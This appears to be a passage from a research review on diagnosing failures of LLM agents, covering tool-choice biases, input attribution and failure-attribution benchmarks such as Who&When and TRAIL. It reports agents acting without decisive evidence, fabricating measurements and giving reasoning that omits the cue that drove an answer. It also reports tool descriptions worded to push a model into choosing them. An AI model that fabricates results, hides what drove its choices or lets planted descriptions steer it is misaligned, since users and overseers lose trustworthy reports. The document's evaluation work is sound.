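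To test more directly what affected the agents, the researchers changed the evidence in 43 single-action cases and ran three configurations, built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash. Making one decisive record unavailable reduced the probability of acting by 37 to 45 percentage points, but the agents still acted in 20 to 23 of the 43 cases. In 22 cases, the researchers could also alter a record so that it ruled out the action, which reduced the probability by 55 to 70 points.

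So the evidence did influence the agents, but in about half the cases they acted without a record that should have been decisive. In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the record, though Lin and colleagues note that it may not have noticed, before acting, that the record was missing.

In further variants of the cases with the missing record, the person making the request claimed to have checked the record and found it satisfactory. Oddly, the agents became much more cautious in these variants.

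| Condition, with the record still missing | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other change | 23 of 43 acted | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
| Relevant tool results presented together | 18 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 |
| Requester claims the record was satisfactory | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

The claim may have drawn the agents' attention to the missing record, or they may have found it suspicious. By contrast, an explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect on any of the three.

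### When the tool's position or description decides

An agent may have a good reason to call a tool but choose which one to call for irrelevant reasons. Researchers can test for this by giving the agent tools that do the same thing.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of the same tool, with the same description and arguments. GPT-4.1 correctly used the copy listed first in 80.2% of cases and the second copy in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B used the first in 76.7% and never used the second. The copies' names ended in 1 and 2, which may have contributed to the preference for the first. Putting GPT-4.1's two rates into the formula for $R$ from the previous section gives 0.83, so at least 83% of its correct calls to the first copy were due to the copy's place in the list or the digit in its name.

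The wording of a tool's description also affects whether a model chooses it. Faghih and colleagues took two otherwise identical tools and added a sentence to one description claiming that the tool was the most effective for the purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. Averaged over both list orders, GPT-4.1 then used that tool in 78.3% of cases and the one with the unedited description in 10.5%. Stating that the tool was "actively maintained" had a similar effect on GPT-4.1 but a much weaker one on Qwen2.5-7B.

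Real tools that do the same job usually come from different providers and have different names and descriptions. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five such tools, for jobs like weather forecasts and translation, with 100 requests per group. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once. If $P_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$ out of $K$, the bias is:

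$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

Tool bias is the share of calls that would have to go to a different tool for all tools to be used equally. With five tools, an equal share is 20%. If one tool receives 60% of the calls and the others 10% each, the bias is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1), or 0.4. Applying the same formula to positions in the tool list gives the position bias.

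Blankenstein and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, and found that the average of each model's position bias and tool bias was between 0.25 and 0.38. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a position bias of 0.50 and a tool bias of 0.25, while Qwen3-235B showed the reverse pattern, at 0.17 and 0.33. The best predictor of which tool a model preferred was how closely the tool's description matched the request, although no factor they examined fully explained the choices.

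Splitting calls equally among five equivalent tools is a sensible standard of fairness to competing providers, but an agent that always picks the same one has not made a mistake. However, if the agent writes that it chose that tool because it returns weather forecasts, the reason can't explain the choice, since all five tools return them.

No study appears to have tested whether agents' rationales mention a tool's position or the wording of its description when one of these decided the choice. Blankenstein and colleagues had their models write a short chain of thought before each call, but their bias measures use only the choices. A researcher could turn this setup into a hint test by reversing the list of tools.

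The closest evidence is about a model's answers rather than its tool choices. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) describes a case where a tool's output revealed a user's political preference before the model advised on a county vote about resettling refugees. GPT-OSS-120B gave an answer that matched the preference, but its reasoning never mentioned the preference. The example was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

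Training can teach agents to call tools for irrelevant reasons. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that agents trained by reinforcement learning can learn to call a tool whenever the prompt contains a superficial cue that appeared with that tool during training. The habit largely disappeared when the cue and the type of task coincided less than about 80% of the time. Rewarding agents for calling a tool only when an LLM judge rated the call necessary also removed the habit, without making them worse at the tasks. These were controlled experiments on synthetic data, and the paper does not establish whether ordinary training has the same effect.

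Irrelevant context may also affect a tool call's arguments. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test for agents that store notes about their users. For instance, a note that a user likes bargains should not lead an agent to choose a less secure setting when that user asks for a backup. The test compares the arguments the agent chooses with no notes, with neutral notes and with notes that reflect a particular bias. It includes neutral notes because any extra text might change the arguments a little.

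### Tracing a call back to its context

All these experiments vary a suspected influence. Input attribution instead works back from the call to estimate which parts of the context drove it. The most direct method is to delete each earlier entry in turn and measure how much less likely the call becomes. This requires at least one run of the model per entry and access to the model's probabilities, which many providers don't offer.

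*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method also needs a more specific question. Suppose an airline agent cancels a reservation. It decided to cancel because of the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but it copied the reservation number from the customer's first message. "What caused this call?" therefore has no single answer, so part of the input to the paper's method is a question such as "Which policy governed this action?" or "Where did this number come from?"

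The method uses a small open-weight model as a stand-in for the agent's own model:

1. A template describes an alternative action that lacks whatever the question is about. For a question about the reservation number, the alternative would proceed without committing to that number.
2. The small model receives the history and a choice between the real action and the alternative, labelled A and B. The method measures how strongly the model favours the real action, then swaps the labels and averages the two results to get a preference $J$.
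3. For each token in the history, the method calculates how sensitive $J$ is to a tiny change in the token's embedding $e_i$, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model.
4. It gives more weight to tokens whose embeddings are similar to those of the words in the question $q$.

The score of a token is therefore:

$$w_i(q) = \left\|\nabla_{e_i} J\right\|_1 \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{R(i,q)}{\tau}\right)$$

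Here $R(i,q)$ is the similarity to the question and $\tau$ controls how much it counts. To score a whole entry, the method adds up its tokens' scores and divides the sum by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long entries don't score higher just because they are long. The small model processes the history only three times, compared with 41 to 64 times for the deletion methods that Liu and colleagues tested.

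The validation benchmark has 1,396 questions about agents' actions, each with one correct source in the history. GPT-5.6 drafted the annotations and people checked them, with two reviewers agreeing on 97.2% of the cases they both examined. The main test used 1,041 questions about actions by GPT-4.1. Three small models together found the right source 64.5% of the time, with another LLM choosing among their candidates when they disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read only the history and the question, found the right source 60.4% of the time but was slightly better at finding the entries that linked the source to the action.

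The rankings did depend on the question. In one test, Liu and colleagues changed the question but kept the history and action fixed. They measured how high the method ranked the original question's source by averaging 1 divided by its rank. The average was 0.67 with the original question, 0.51 with a vague one and 0.36 with a question about something else.

All of this measures agreement with a careful reader about where information came from. The method never queries GPT-4.1, so it can't detect an influence peculiar to that model. For example, if GPT-4.1 called a tool because it came first in the list, the method might still point to a relevant policy, and the benchmark would count that as correct. Liu and colleagues state that their traces are distinct from causal attribution inside the acting model. In a separate comparison on open-weight agents, some small models ranked the sources better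 than the agent's own model did, which makes sense if the task is to find documented sources.

Chaduvula and colleagues compared attribution with trace-based diagnosis and concluded that attribution can't reliably locate failures in an agent's run. They used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its input features, but for their airline runs those features were the six fault labels GPT-5 had assigned to each run. The prediction came from a simple statistical model trained to predict whether the run had succeeded. SHAP ranked misalignment with the user's intent, inconsistent tracking of the task's state and incorrect tool calls as the most influential labels.

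That ranking describes the statistical model. SHAP never received the agent's prompt or its individual steps, so it could not find the step that went wrong. The comparison shows that a list of generally important faults is a poor substitute for reading a particular trace. We can learn little from it about methods that work on the trace itself, such as the one Liu and colleagues use. The paper also reports 28 successful airline runs while its percentages imply 31, so its figures need some care.

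### Step 3 of the refund

At step 3, the agent needed to open a document because the search had found two policies and the agent knew neither rate. It chose the right tool but gave it the wrong argument. If the search results showed the dates, the agent had enough evidence to choose the right document. Its rationale ("the newest policy applies") was a good reason to open the newer policy instead.

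A grader who checked the tool and the rationale separately, without comparing the rationale with the argument, would miss the error.

The problem would show up in the ledger at step 6, the payment. Step 3 would not count as a consequential action under Lin and colleagues' rules, because opening a document changes nothing outside the agent. The payment does count, and it requires the rate in the current policy. The agent had read only the 2024 policy, which can't establish the 2026 rate, just as charge C1 can't establish the amount of C2. The payment would have been unsupported even if both policies had granted 10%.

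A good attribution method would correctly trace the 2024 document identifier to the search results at step 2, which contained both identifiers. This would show where the agent got the identifier, but not why it picked that one over the other.

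## Locating the decisive error by reading the trace

A failed run often contains several bad steps, and a developer has to decide which one to fix. Most research on this problem uses a definition from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They wrote it for systems in which several agents take turns, but it works for a single agent too. They also released Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs.

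### The earliest mistake that decides the outcome

Let $Z(\tau)$ be the outcome of a run $\tau$, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. Suppose agent $i$ makes a mistake at step $t$. Now imagine replacing that action with a correct one, keeping everything before it and letting the later steps adjust. Call the corrected run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if the original run failed and the corrected one succeeds:

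$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = Z(\tau)\,\bigl(1 - Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr)$$

This product is 1 for a decisive mistake and 0 for any other. A run can contain several decisive mistakes, so the target is the earliest:

$$(i^*,t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t):\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t$$

In the refund run, opening the 2024 policy at step 3 was decisive, because the 2026 policy would have led to a payment of 8 euros. The reviewer's approval at step 5 was also decisive, because a proper check would have stopped the wrong payment. Step 3 came first, so the right answer is the first agent at step 3. A redundant search would not be decisive, because removing it would not change the payment.

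Zhang and colleagues had three experts read the logs and judge what a correction would have done, without correcting and re-running anything. This took the experts 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. A high score on Who&When therefore means agreement with expert opinion about what would have happened.

Of the 184 runs, 126 come from teams of agents that a program assembled for each question. These runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs specialised agents, such as one that browses the web. These runs have between 5 and 130 steps.

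### Three ways to read a failed run

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures for an LLM judge:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads the trace one step at a time, decides whether the latest step is a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds.
- **Binary search:** the judge decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

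The judge was GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It graded the runs once with the correct answer to the agents' task and once without, and the table shows the average of the two.

| Procedure | Right agent, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
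| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole trace at once was best for naming the agent, at 53.5%, and reading it step by step was best for naming the step, at 14.2%. These are the paper's headline figures, averaged over the two groups of runs.

A judge has to compare what several agents did to name the one responsible for a failure. If the orchestrator asked for the wrong thing and the browser fetched it, the browser's output looks wrong until the judge considers the instruction and what followed. A judge that reads the log step by step may decide before it has seen enough. Naming the step also requires picking out a single entry, which Zhang and colleagues suggest is harder in a long log.

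Both incremental procedures struggle with long runs because each additional judgment is another chance for error. A step-by-step judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps has only a 38% chance of reaching a decisive mistake at step 20 without stopping too soon. A binary search through 100 steps takes about seven decisions, and a judge that gets each one right 80% of the time will get all seven right only 21% of the time. Accuracy fell as runs got longer for all three procedures, and on runs of 93 to 130 steps they almost never found the right step.

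On the short runs, the all-at-once judge named the right step less often than random choice would, and so did all three procedures when they weren't given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the step-by-step judge also named the right agent in only 26.0% of short runs, compared with 29.1% for random choice. Scoring below chance suggests that the judge's errors are systematic, since scattered errors would leave its accuracy close to chance.

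Zhang and colleagues combined the procedures by first using the all-at-once judge to identify the agent responsible for the error, then checking only that agent's steps one by one. On the long runs, this raised step accuracy to 12.3% but used about 149,000 tokens per run, compared with 17,000 for reading the trace once.

Newer models have improved the results of binary search more than those of reading all at once. In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on all 184 runs with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Binary search found the right step in 31.5% to 37.5% of runs, roughly double GPT-4o's rate. Reading all at once found it in 14.7% to 17.9%, compared with about 10% for GPT-4o.

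But the all-at-once judges were often very close. GLM-5.2 identified the exact step in 17.9% of runs and an adjacent step in another 28.8%. The judge may have found the right passage and then miscounted, or picked an instruction instead of the reply to it, but Deng and colleagues don't examine which. A near miss is still useful to a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

### Blaming the step where the failure shows

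Failures usually become visible some time after the error that caused them, and judges tend to pick the step where the failure appears. In *AGENTTRACE*, Wang (2026) planted one bug in each of 550 synthetic runs and used GPT-4 as the judge to identify the step that caused the failure. The judge was wrong in 173 runs, and in 82 of those (47.4%) it picked the step where the failure appeared.

This happened even though the prompt identified the failed step and asked for the earliest cause. In one run, a coding agent wrote a single equals sign where a comparison needs two. A reviewer approved the code, a third agent's test crashed, and GPT-4 chose the test as the cause. Of the other errors, 45 were next to the right step and 31 were at an intermediate step, which may only have passed the fault along.

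GPT-4 is an old model and the runs were invented, so the exact share is unlikely to carry over to current judges. But real traces show a similar weakness. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports that, in Magentic-One runs, a judge found the right step for 52% of decisive errors that came late, 19% of those in the middle and 8% of those early on. A bad plan may look reasonable until the agents have tried to follow it, while the evidence of a late error is often close to it in the trace.

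A tendency to pick out symptoms also limits one of the more encouraging results from Who&When. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each Magentic-One agent was responsible for the failure across the 58 long runs. All three procedures matched the experts' labels in ranking the web-browsing agent first, and two also identified the top two agents correctly. The researchers conclude that such counts are a better basis for improving a system than individual verdicts.

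That is plausible when errors in individual verdicts roughly cancel out. But if a judge consistently blames whichever agent reports the failure, more runs will make the wrong count look more certain. The test covered a single system, and any judge that tended to blame busy agents might have ranked the browser first. A developer could label a few dozen runs by hand and check the judge's counts against them before relying on the rest.

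### How much the missing inputs matter

The Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not the exact prompt and context it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that these omissions make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the runs. Its collection, TraceElephant, has complete records of 220 failures. The failures come from Magentic-One, from Captain-Agent, which assembles a team for each task, and from SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software.

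The best judge that worked from the record alone was an agent that could look up parts of the trace as needed instead of reading everything in one pass. Given the correct outcome, it named the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. Without the correct outcome, these figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%.

| What the judge could see | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
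| Complete trace | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No task instruction, agent configuration or system design | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs to each step | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Removing the inputs lowered step accuracy more than removing the system description did, probably because a judge without the inputs often can't tell whether an agent ignored information or never received it.

The trade-off that Zhang and colleagues found did not appear on TraceElephant. Reading the trace all at once located 28.1% of the steps, compared with 16.7% for reading step by step, and was also slightly better at naming agents. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* suggests that longer traces overloaded the step-by-step judge, whose prompt grows with every step. The best procedure therefore depends on the length and detail of the record, and a developer can't assume that reading step by step always locates the error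 more precisely. Absolute scores on the two collections are hard to compare because TraceElephant defines its target somewhat differently.

### Finding every error

A run may contain faults that didn't decide the outcome but will cause trouble in later runs. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge can find every error in a trace. It contains 148 traces in which experts marked 841 errors, about 5.7 per trace. Some traces come from agents answering research questions and the rest from an agent fixing software. For each error, the judge has to give its category and the entry where it occurred.

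The categories, of which there are more than 20, fall into three groups:

- **Reasoning:** for example, inventing a tool's output, misreading a result or choosing the wrong tool.
- **Planning and coordination:** for example, losing track of earlier instructions or repeating the same call.
- **System execution:** for example, a missing password, a timeout or a service that is down.

Badly formatted output and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the errors. This share is weak evidence about agents in general, because Deshpande and colleagues gave the software agent extra restrictions, such as limits on output length, partly to provoke mistakes.

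The best judge in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both an error's trace entry and its category 18.3% of the time on the research questions and 5.0% on the software tasks. Length was a large part of the difficulty. The software traces averaged over 600,000 tokens, too long for three of the eight models to process. Nearly all the models failed to identify any errors in handling earlier context, but they were better at spotting invented statements.

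Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, reported far higher scores by having the judge grade each model call and tool call separately. The judge rates each model call on how well the output follows instructions and how sound the reasoning is, and each tool call on whether it achieved its purpose. Other measures cover an agent's work as a whole, such as whether it kept repeating calls that didn't help.

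Grading both the individual entries and the run as a whole can catch errors that one level alone would miss. In one example, an agent had to find two measurements in a YouTube video and eventually made them up. The experts had marked four errors in the run: a malformed tool call, a poor search, repeated calls and the invented numbers. Grading individual entries exposed only the malformed call and the invented numbers, while grading the whole run exposed everything except the malformed call.

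The table compares GPT-5.4 reading whole traces with the same model inside this framework.

| Measure | Research questions, whole trace | Research questions, framework | Software tasks, whole trace | Software tasks, framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right entry | 29.2% | 82.3% | 7.0% | 86.0% |
| Right entry and category | 14.6% | 61.6% | 1.4% | 63.8% |

Madvil and colleagues define the first measure as the share of entries flagged by the judge that the experts had also marked. Errors the judge missed don't lower it, so the framework didn't necessarily find 82% or 86% of the errors. About 29% of entries in TRAIL contain an error, so flagging entries at random would score around 29%, well above GPT-5.4's 7.0% on whole software traces.

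GPT-5.4 was much better at recognising which kinds of error those traces contained than at locating them. Its F1 score for categories, which does count missed errors, was 0.50, compared with 0.70 inside the framework. So some of its difficulty may have been in reporting where an error was, since TRAIL identifies each entry by a 16-character code. A judge that grades one entry at a time doesn't have to find or copy the code. This helps a developer who wants to jump to the faulty entry, but it means the twelvefold gain in location overstates the improvement in diagnosis.

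The work comes from Deepchecks, a company that sells software for evaluating AI, and the results would be more convincing if an outside group reproduced them. Madvil and colleagues also document faults in the labels. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The experts marked the tool's entry as the error the first two times and the model's entry the next two, so a judge that consistently chose either one would disagree with two of the four labels.

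MAST, a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, is narrower. It describes 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, based on 200 traces, and Deng and colleagues summarise them as failures of design, coordination and verification. The reviewer's approval of 16 euros in the refund run would be a verification failure. A developer can use this category to decide what kind of repair to consider, such as giving the reviewer the current policy, but it does not identify the decisive step.

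### Following an error through a graph

A list of faults doesn't show which one caused the failure. Several recent methods look for the cause by turning the trace into a graph, in which an arrow from one step to another means the second used something from the first. The judge can then follow bad information back to its source.

DeFA, the method from Deng and colleagues, does this in four stages:

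1. It links tool requests to their results and instructions to the steps that carried them out. An LLM then adds links wherever a step used earlier content.
2. It looks for steps that may violate the task's requirements. For a long trace, the LLM reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.
3. It traces where each suspicious step got its information and whether later steps adopted, worsened or corrected the error.
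4. A final LLM judge asks of each candidate whether a correct alternative was available at that point and whether it would have saved the run.

In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in the top ten of two rankings. They answered five, but the correct answer was six. The graph connected step 12, where an agent retrieved a ranking, to step 16, where another agent compared the two lists, and to step 19, which gave the count. The table retrieved at step 12 correctly had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, the agent left that film out and counted the eleventh instead, and step 19 repeated the result. DeFA identified step 16 as the decisive error, as the experts had.

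On all 184 runs, DeFA with GLM-5.2 named the right agent in 72.3% and the right step in 52.7%. With the same model, the best of the seven methods that Deng and colleagues compared it with named the right step in 43.5%. Removing the graph's links between errors lowered step accuracy even when the final judge chose from the same candidates, which suggests that the links themselves were useful. Deng and colleagues also fed DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. The agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own diagnoses. This suggests that a tracer can help even if it names the wrong step about half the time, at least when another system combines its lessons.

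*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which adds a description of what should have happened. CHIEF divides the run into subtasks, and an LLM writes the goal of each one, the conditions that must already hold, the evidence to check and the criteria for success. CHIEF works backwards from the end, narrowing its search from subtasks to agents to steps. Finally, it discards errors that came from an earlier step or that the agents later corrected.

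On the long Who&When runs, the graph alone raised step accuracy from 5.2% to 19.0% but lowered agent accuracy from 50.0% to 37.9%. Wang and colleagues think the extra structure overwhelmed the judge. With the descriptions and the final screening added, CHIEF reached 29.3% step accuracy and 77.6% agent accuracy. However, if one of those descriptions is wrong, the judge will look for the error in the wrong place.

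Some failures come from loops rather than from bad information passed between steps. For example, two agents can keep trying the same search without getting anywhere. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) build a second graph for these loops and look for the step that started or sustained each one. They then have an LLM consider up to four candidates from the two graphs and judge which repair would have saved the run. They report step accuracy 3.45 points above the previous best on the long Who&When runs and 4.40 points above it on the short ones. The gain on the long runs amounts to two of 58 runs, so it could easily be chance.

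### Training a model to trace errors

The graph methods rely on a general-purpose LLM and a lot of instructions. Another approach is to train a small model specifically to identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. The main obstacle is a shortage of labelled failures, since experts need hours to label a few dozen.

AgenTracer, released in 2025, gets its labels automatically. According to Deng and colleagues, it uses counterfactual replay and planted faults. In a replay, the program changes a step of a failed run and lets the agents continue. If the run now succeeds, the step mattered. To plant a fault, the program changes a step of a successful run. In a successful version of the refund, for example, it could replace the 2026 policy with the 2024 one at step 3. If the agents then paid 16 euros, the program could label step 3 as the error without an expert's help. Reinforcement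 learning then rewards an 8-billion-parameter model for naming both the right agent and the right step.

GraphTracer, another 8-billion-parameter model, combines the two approaches by training on examples created from graphs of information flow. The table gives the results that Wang and colleagues report for these methods on Who&When, with each method given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Agent, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, short runs | Step, long runs |
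|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 61.1% | 50.0% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| AgenTracer | 69.6% | 69.1% | 42.9% | 20.7% |
| GraphTracer | 76.6% | 74.9% | 50.0% | 28.6% |
| CHIEF | 76.8% | 77.6% | 52.0% | 29.3% |

CHIEF and GraphTracer are too close to rank with confidence, but all three methods are far better at finding the decisive step than a judge that reads the whole trace at once. In long runs, they still miss about 70% or more of the decisive steps. Only FAMAS, which re-runs the task many times, did better on long runs in that comparison, finding 41.4%.

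A trained tracer takes little compute to run, which matters to a company with thousands of failures a day, but it may have learned patterns specific to the systems in its training data. CHIEF needs no training, but uses about 55,000 tokens on each long run. Deng and colleagues did not compare DeFA with CHIEF or with either trained model. Weighting CHIEF's results by the number of runs gives a step accuracy of about 45% when it is given the correct answer and 40% when it is not. DeFA reached 52.7%, but the two methods used different models, so the difference may not be due to the method.

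### Planted errors are easier to find

The choice of test set affects these scores more than the choice of method. Deng and colleagues also tested DeFA on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose creators inserted the errors deliberately. DeFA found the right step in 76.3% to 80.3% of them, depending on the model. Judges that read the whole trace found it in 68.3% to 71.7%, although the same judges found it in no more than 17.9% of runs on the original Who&When. In Wang's synthetic runs, even GPT-4 was right 68.5% of the time.

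Planted errors may stand out because they don't fit the rest of the run. A natural error often looks sensible to the model that made it, and perhaps to a similar model acting as judge. The synthetic runs were also short and predictable. Wang's method, which uses no LLM to diagnose a failure, scored 94.9% on them, and a version that used only each step's position scored 87.3%.

The labels also differ. Someone who plants an error knows exactly where it is, whereas experts agreed on the labels for the natural failures in Who&When after discussion. Some of the difference between 18% and 70% may therefore come from runs in which the judge's answer differed from the experts' label but was reasonable.

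## What the labels in failure-attribution benchmarks measure

Failure-attribution benchmarks score a judge as correct when the agent or step it names matches a label. Nobody can look up the true decisive step of a natural failure, so the label is itself a diagnosis, made by people, models or a program using a particular definition. A judge's answer may differ from the label because the judge misread the trace, or because it read the trace well but applied a different definition.

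### How far people and models agree

The three experts who labelled Who&When settled doubtful cases by discussion. A label that needed discussion counts as much in a judge's score as one that was obvious to all three.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports how well the annotators of TraceElephant agreed before they discussed anything. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much the annotators disagreed, $D_o$, with how much they would disagree by chance, $D_e$:

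$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. It was 0.72 for which agent was responsible for the failure and 0.64 for which step. For example, if two annotators would name different steps 90% of the time by chance, an alpha of 0.64 means that they named different steps about 32% of the time. The annotators had complete traces, so missing inputs can't explain much of this disagreement.

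The best judges find only about 30% of the steps in TraceElephant, so disagreement among experts is probably not the main reason the judges' scores are low. Disagreement would matter more when comparing a judge that scored 70% with one that scored 80%.

LLMs can label far more runs than experts can, but when they work independently, they rarely name the same step. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), judges read 47 failed runs with 10 successful ones mixed in as decoys. Three judges from different model families named the same step in 3 of the 57 runs. The most similar pair of models, GPT-5.5 and o3, named the same step in 21. The GPT-6 judges found a mistake in nearly every failed run, but also in 8 of the 10 successful ones.

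A dataset that kept only the unanimous cases would therefore be small and probably full of obvious agent errors. Some of its labels could also be mistakes that the models share, and a new judge built on a similar model would be scored as correct for repeating them.

A label that matches a person's can also be wrong. The same study measured the agent's chance of success before and after some of the labelled steps. A decisive error should lower that chance, but the chance did not fall at 9 of the 12 steps a model had labelled or at 5 of the 10 a person had labelled. These samples are small, but they suggest that many plausible labels don't mark the decisive error.

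### Three definitions, three culprits

Some disagreement comes from the definition. In the refund example, the earliest-correction rule behind Who&When blames the first agent at step 3.

TraceElephant's rule looks for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Let $\mathcal{C}(\tau_{\le t})$ be all the feasible ways a run could continue after step $t$, and let $Z$ be 1 for failure, as before. The decisive step is then:

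$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau_{\le t} \oplus \tau') = 1 \text{ for every } \tau' \in \mathcal{C}(\tau_{\le t})\}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins the steps already taken to a possible continuation. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* adds that an early mistake is still recoverable if a later agent has the job of catching it. If that agent misses the mistake, it is blamed for the failure. In the refund run, the blame therefore falls on the reviewer at step 5.

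Taken literally, though, the formula doesn't attribute the failure to the reviewer, because the first agent could still have reread the policy after the approval and paid 8 euros. An annotator can choose step 5 only by deciding that rereading the policy was not a feasible continuation, perhaps because no agent had instructions to do so. The label then depends on a judgment about the agents' roles as well as on the trace.

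*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) uses a third rule, which looks for the earliest database change after which the actions in a reference solution can no longer produce the right result. Neither opening a document nor giving an approval changes the database, so this rule would attribute the failure to the payment.

| Rule | Step blamed in the refund | Repair it suggests |
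|---|---|---|
| Earliest correction that saves the run | 3, opening the 2024 policy | Make the agent open the policy it has chosen |
| Earliest point of inevitable failure, given the agents' roles | 5, the reviewer's approval | Give the reviewer the current policy |
| Earliest change that the reference solution can't undo | 6, the payment | Check the amount before money moves |

All three repairs are sensible, so a developer might want all three answers. But if a judge named step 3, the same reading of the trace would be right under the first rule and wrong under the other two.

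A benchmark's labels also depend on what it allows as a cause of failure. *ReCast* considers only the model's own actions, so a search engine that returned a corrupted document could never be labelled the cause. It also warns that labelling one step as the cause does not mean the other steps are free of errors.

### Failures with several decisive steps or none

Under the earliest-correction rule, the label for the refund run records step 3 but omits step 5, which was also decisive. Runs often contain several errors. Naagarajan and Streif examined 143 traces in TRAIL and found that 81% contain more than one marked error, though not every marked error decides the outcome.

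A failure may also have no decisive step. Suppose the refund agent had used the wrong rate and, independently, sent the money to the wrong customer. The run would still have failed if only one mistake were corrected, so neither would be decisive. Or suppose the agent had looked up the order and then stopped. None of its actions would have prevented the right payment, so none would have made the failure inevitable.

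Naagarajan and Streif call the second case an omission and found that it dominated their data. They used τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline or retail customers and passes if the database ends in the right state. At each point in a failed run, they checked whether the reference actions could still produce that state. If they could at one point but not at the next, the run had a decisive step that replay could verify.

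Only 66 of 596 failed runs (11.1%) had a step after which the task could no longer be done. The share was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail. In the other runs, the agent had typically handed the customer to a human or stopped while the task could still be done. These runs also need a label, so Naagarajan and Streif mark the point where the agent gave up, and state that this is a convention.

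The 11.1% comes from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and is not a general rate. On telecom tasks in τ²-bench, a newer version of the benchmark, 87% of GPT-4.1's failures had a verified decisive step. For a coding agent, the share was 7.6% when the repaired program had to pass its checks, and 52.4% when it was enough that the reference repair could still be applied to the code.

A failure can have a cause worth finding even when the replay test identifies no decisive step. The test checks whether a perfect successor could still finish the task. For example, an agent might misread a policy early on, wrongly conclude that it can't help, and hand over the customer. The replay would show nothing irreversible, but correcting the misreading might have led the same agent to succeed. In that case, the misreading would be decisive under the rule for Who&When.

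### Scoring well without reading the trace

If labels tend to fall in one place, a rule that always names that place will score well. This is a positional baseline, and Naagarajan and Streif propose comparing every method with one:

1. For each failed run, three rules name the first, middle and last step. The accuracy of a random choice is also calculated.
2. The rule that does best on a random half of the runs is scored on the other half. Repeating this over many random splits avoids choosing a rule because it happened to suit the runs that test it.
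3. The method's gain is its accuracy minus that of the best rule: $L = \mathrm{Acc}(f) - A_{\mathrm{pos}}$.
4. A statistical test checks whether the gain could be chance, with a stricter threshold when there are many comparisons.

The calculation needs only the published labels, the length of each run and the method's answers. The table shows the best rule for several groups of runs.

| Failed runs | Best rule | Accuracy of that rule | Random choice |
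|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, Llama-3.1-8B | Last step | 96% | 31% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama-3.1-8B | Last step | 88% | 50% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama-3.1-70B | Last step | 67% | 14% |
| Who&When, short runs | First step | 16% | 12% |
| Who&When, long runs | Last step | 12% | 4% |

The scores of 67% to 96% apply only to the three τ-bench groups, where most failures are omissions and the labelling convention puts the answer at or near the end. On 38 failures with a verified decisive step, the best rule scored 44%, compared with 43% for random choice. Who&When has no comparable shortcut, although some methods compare poorly with even its modest baselines.

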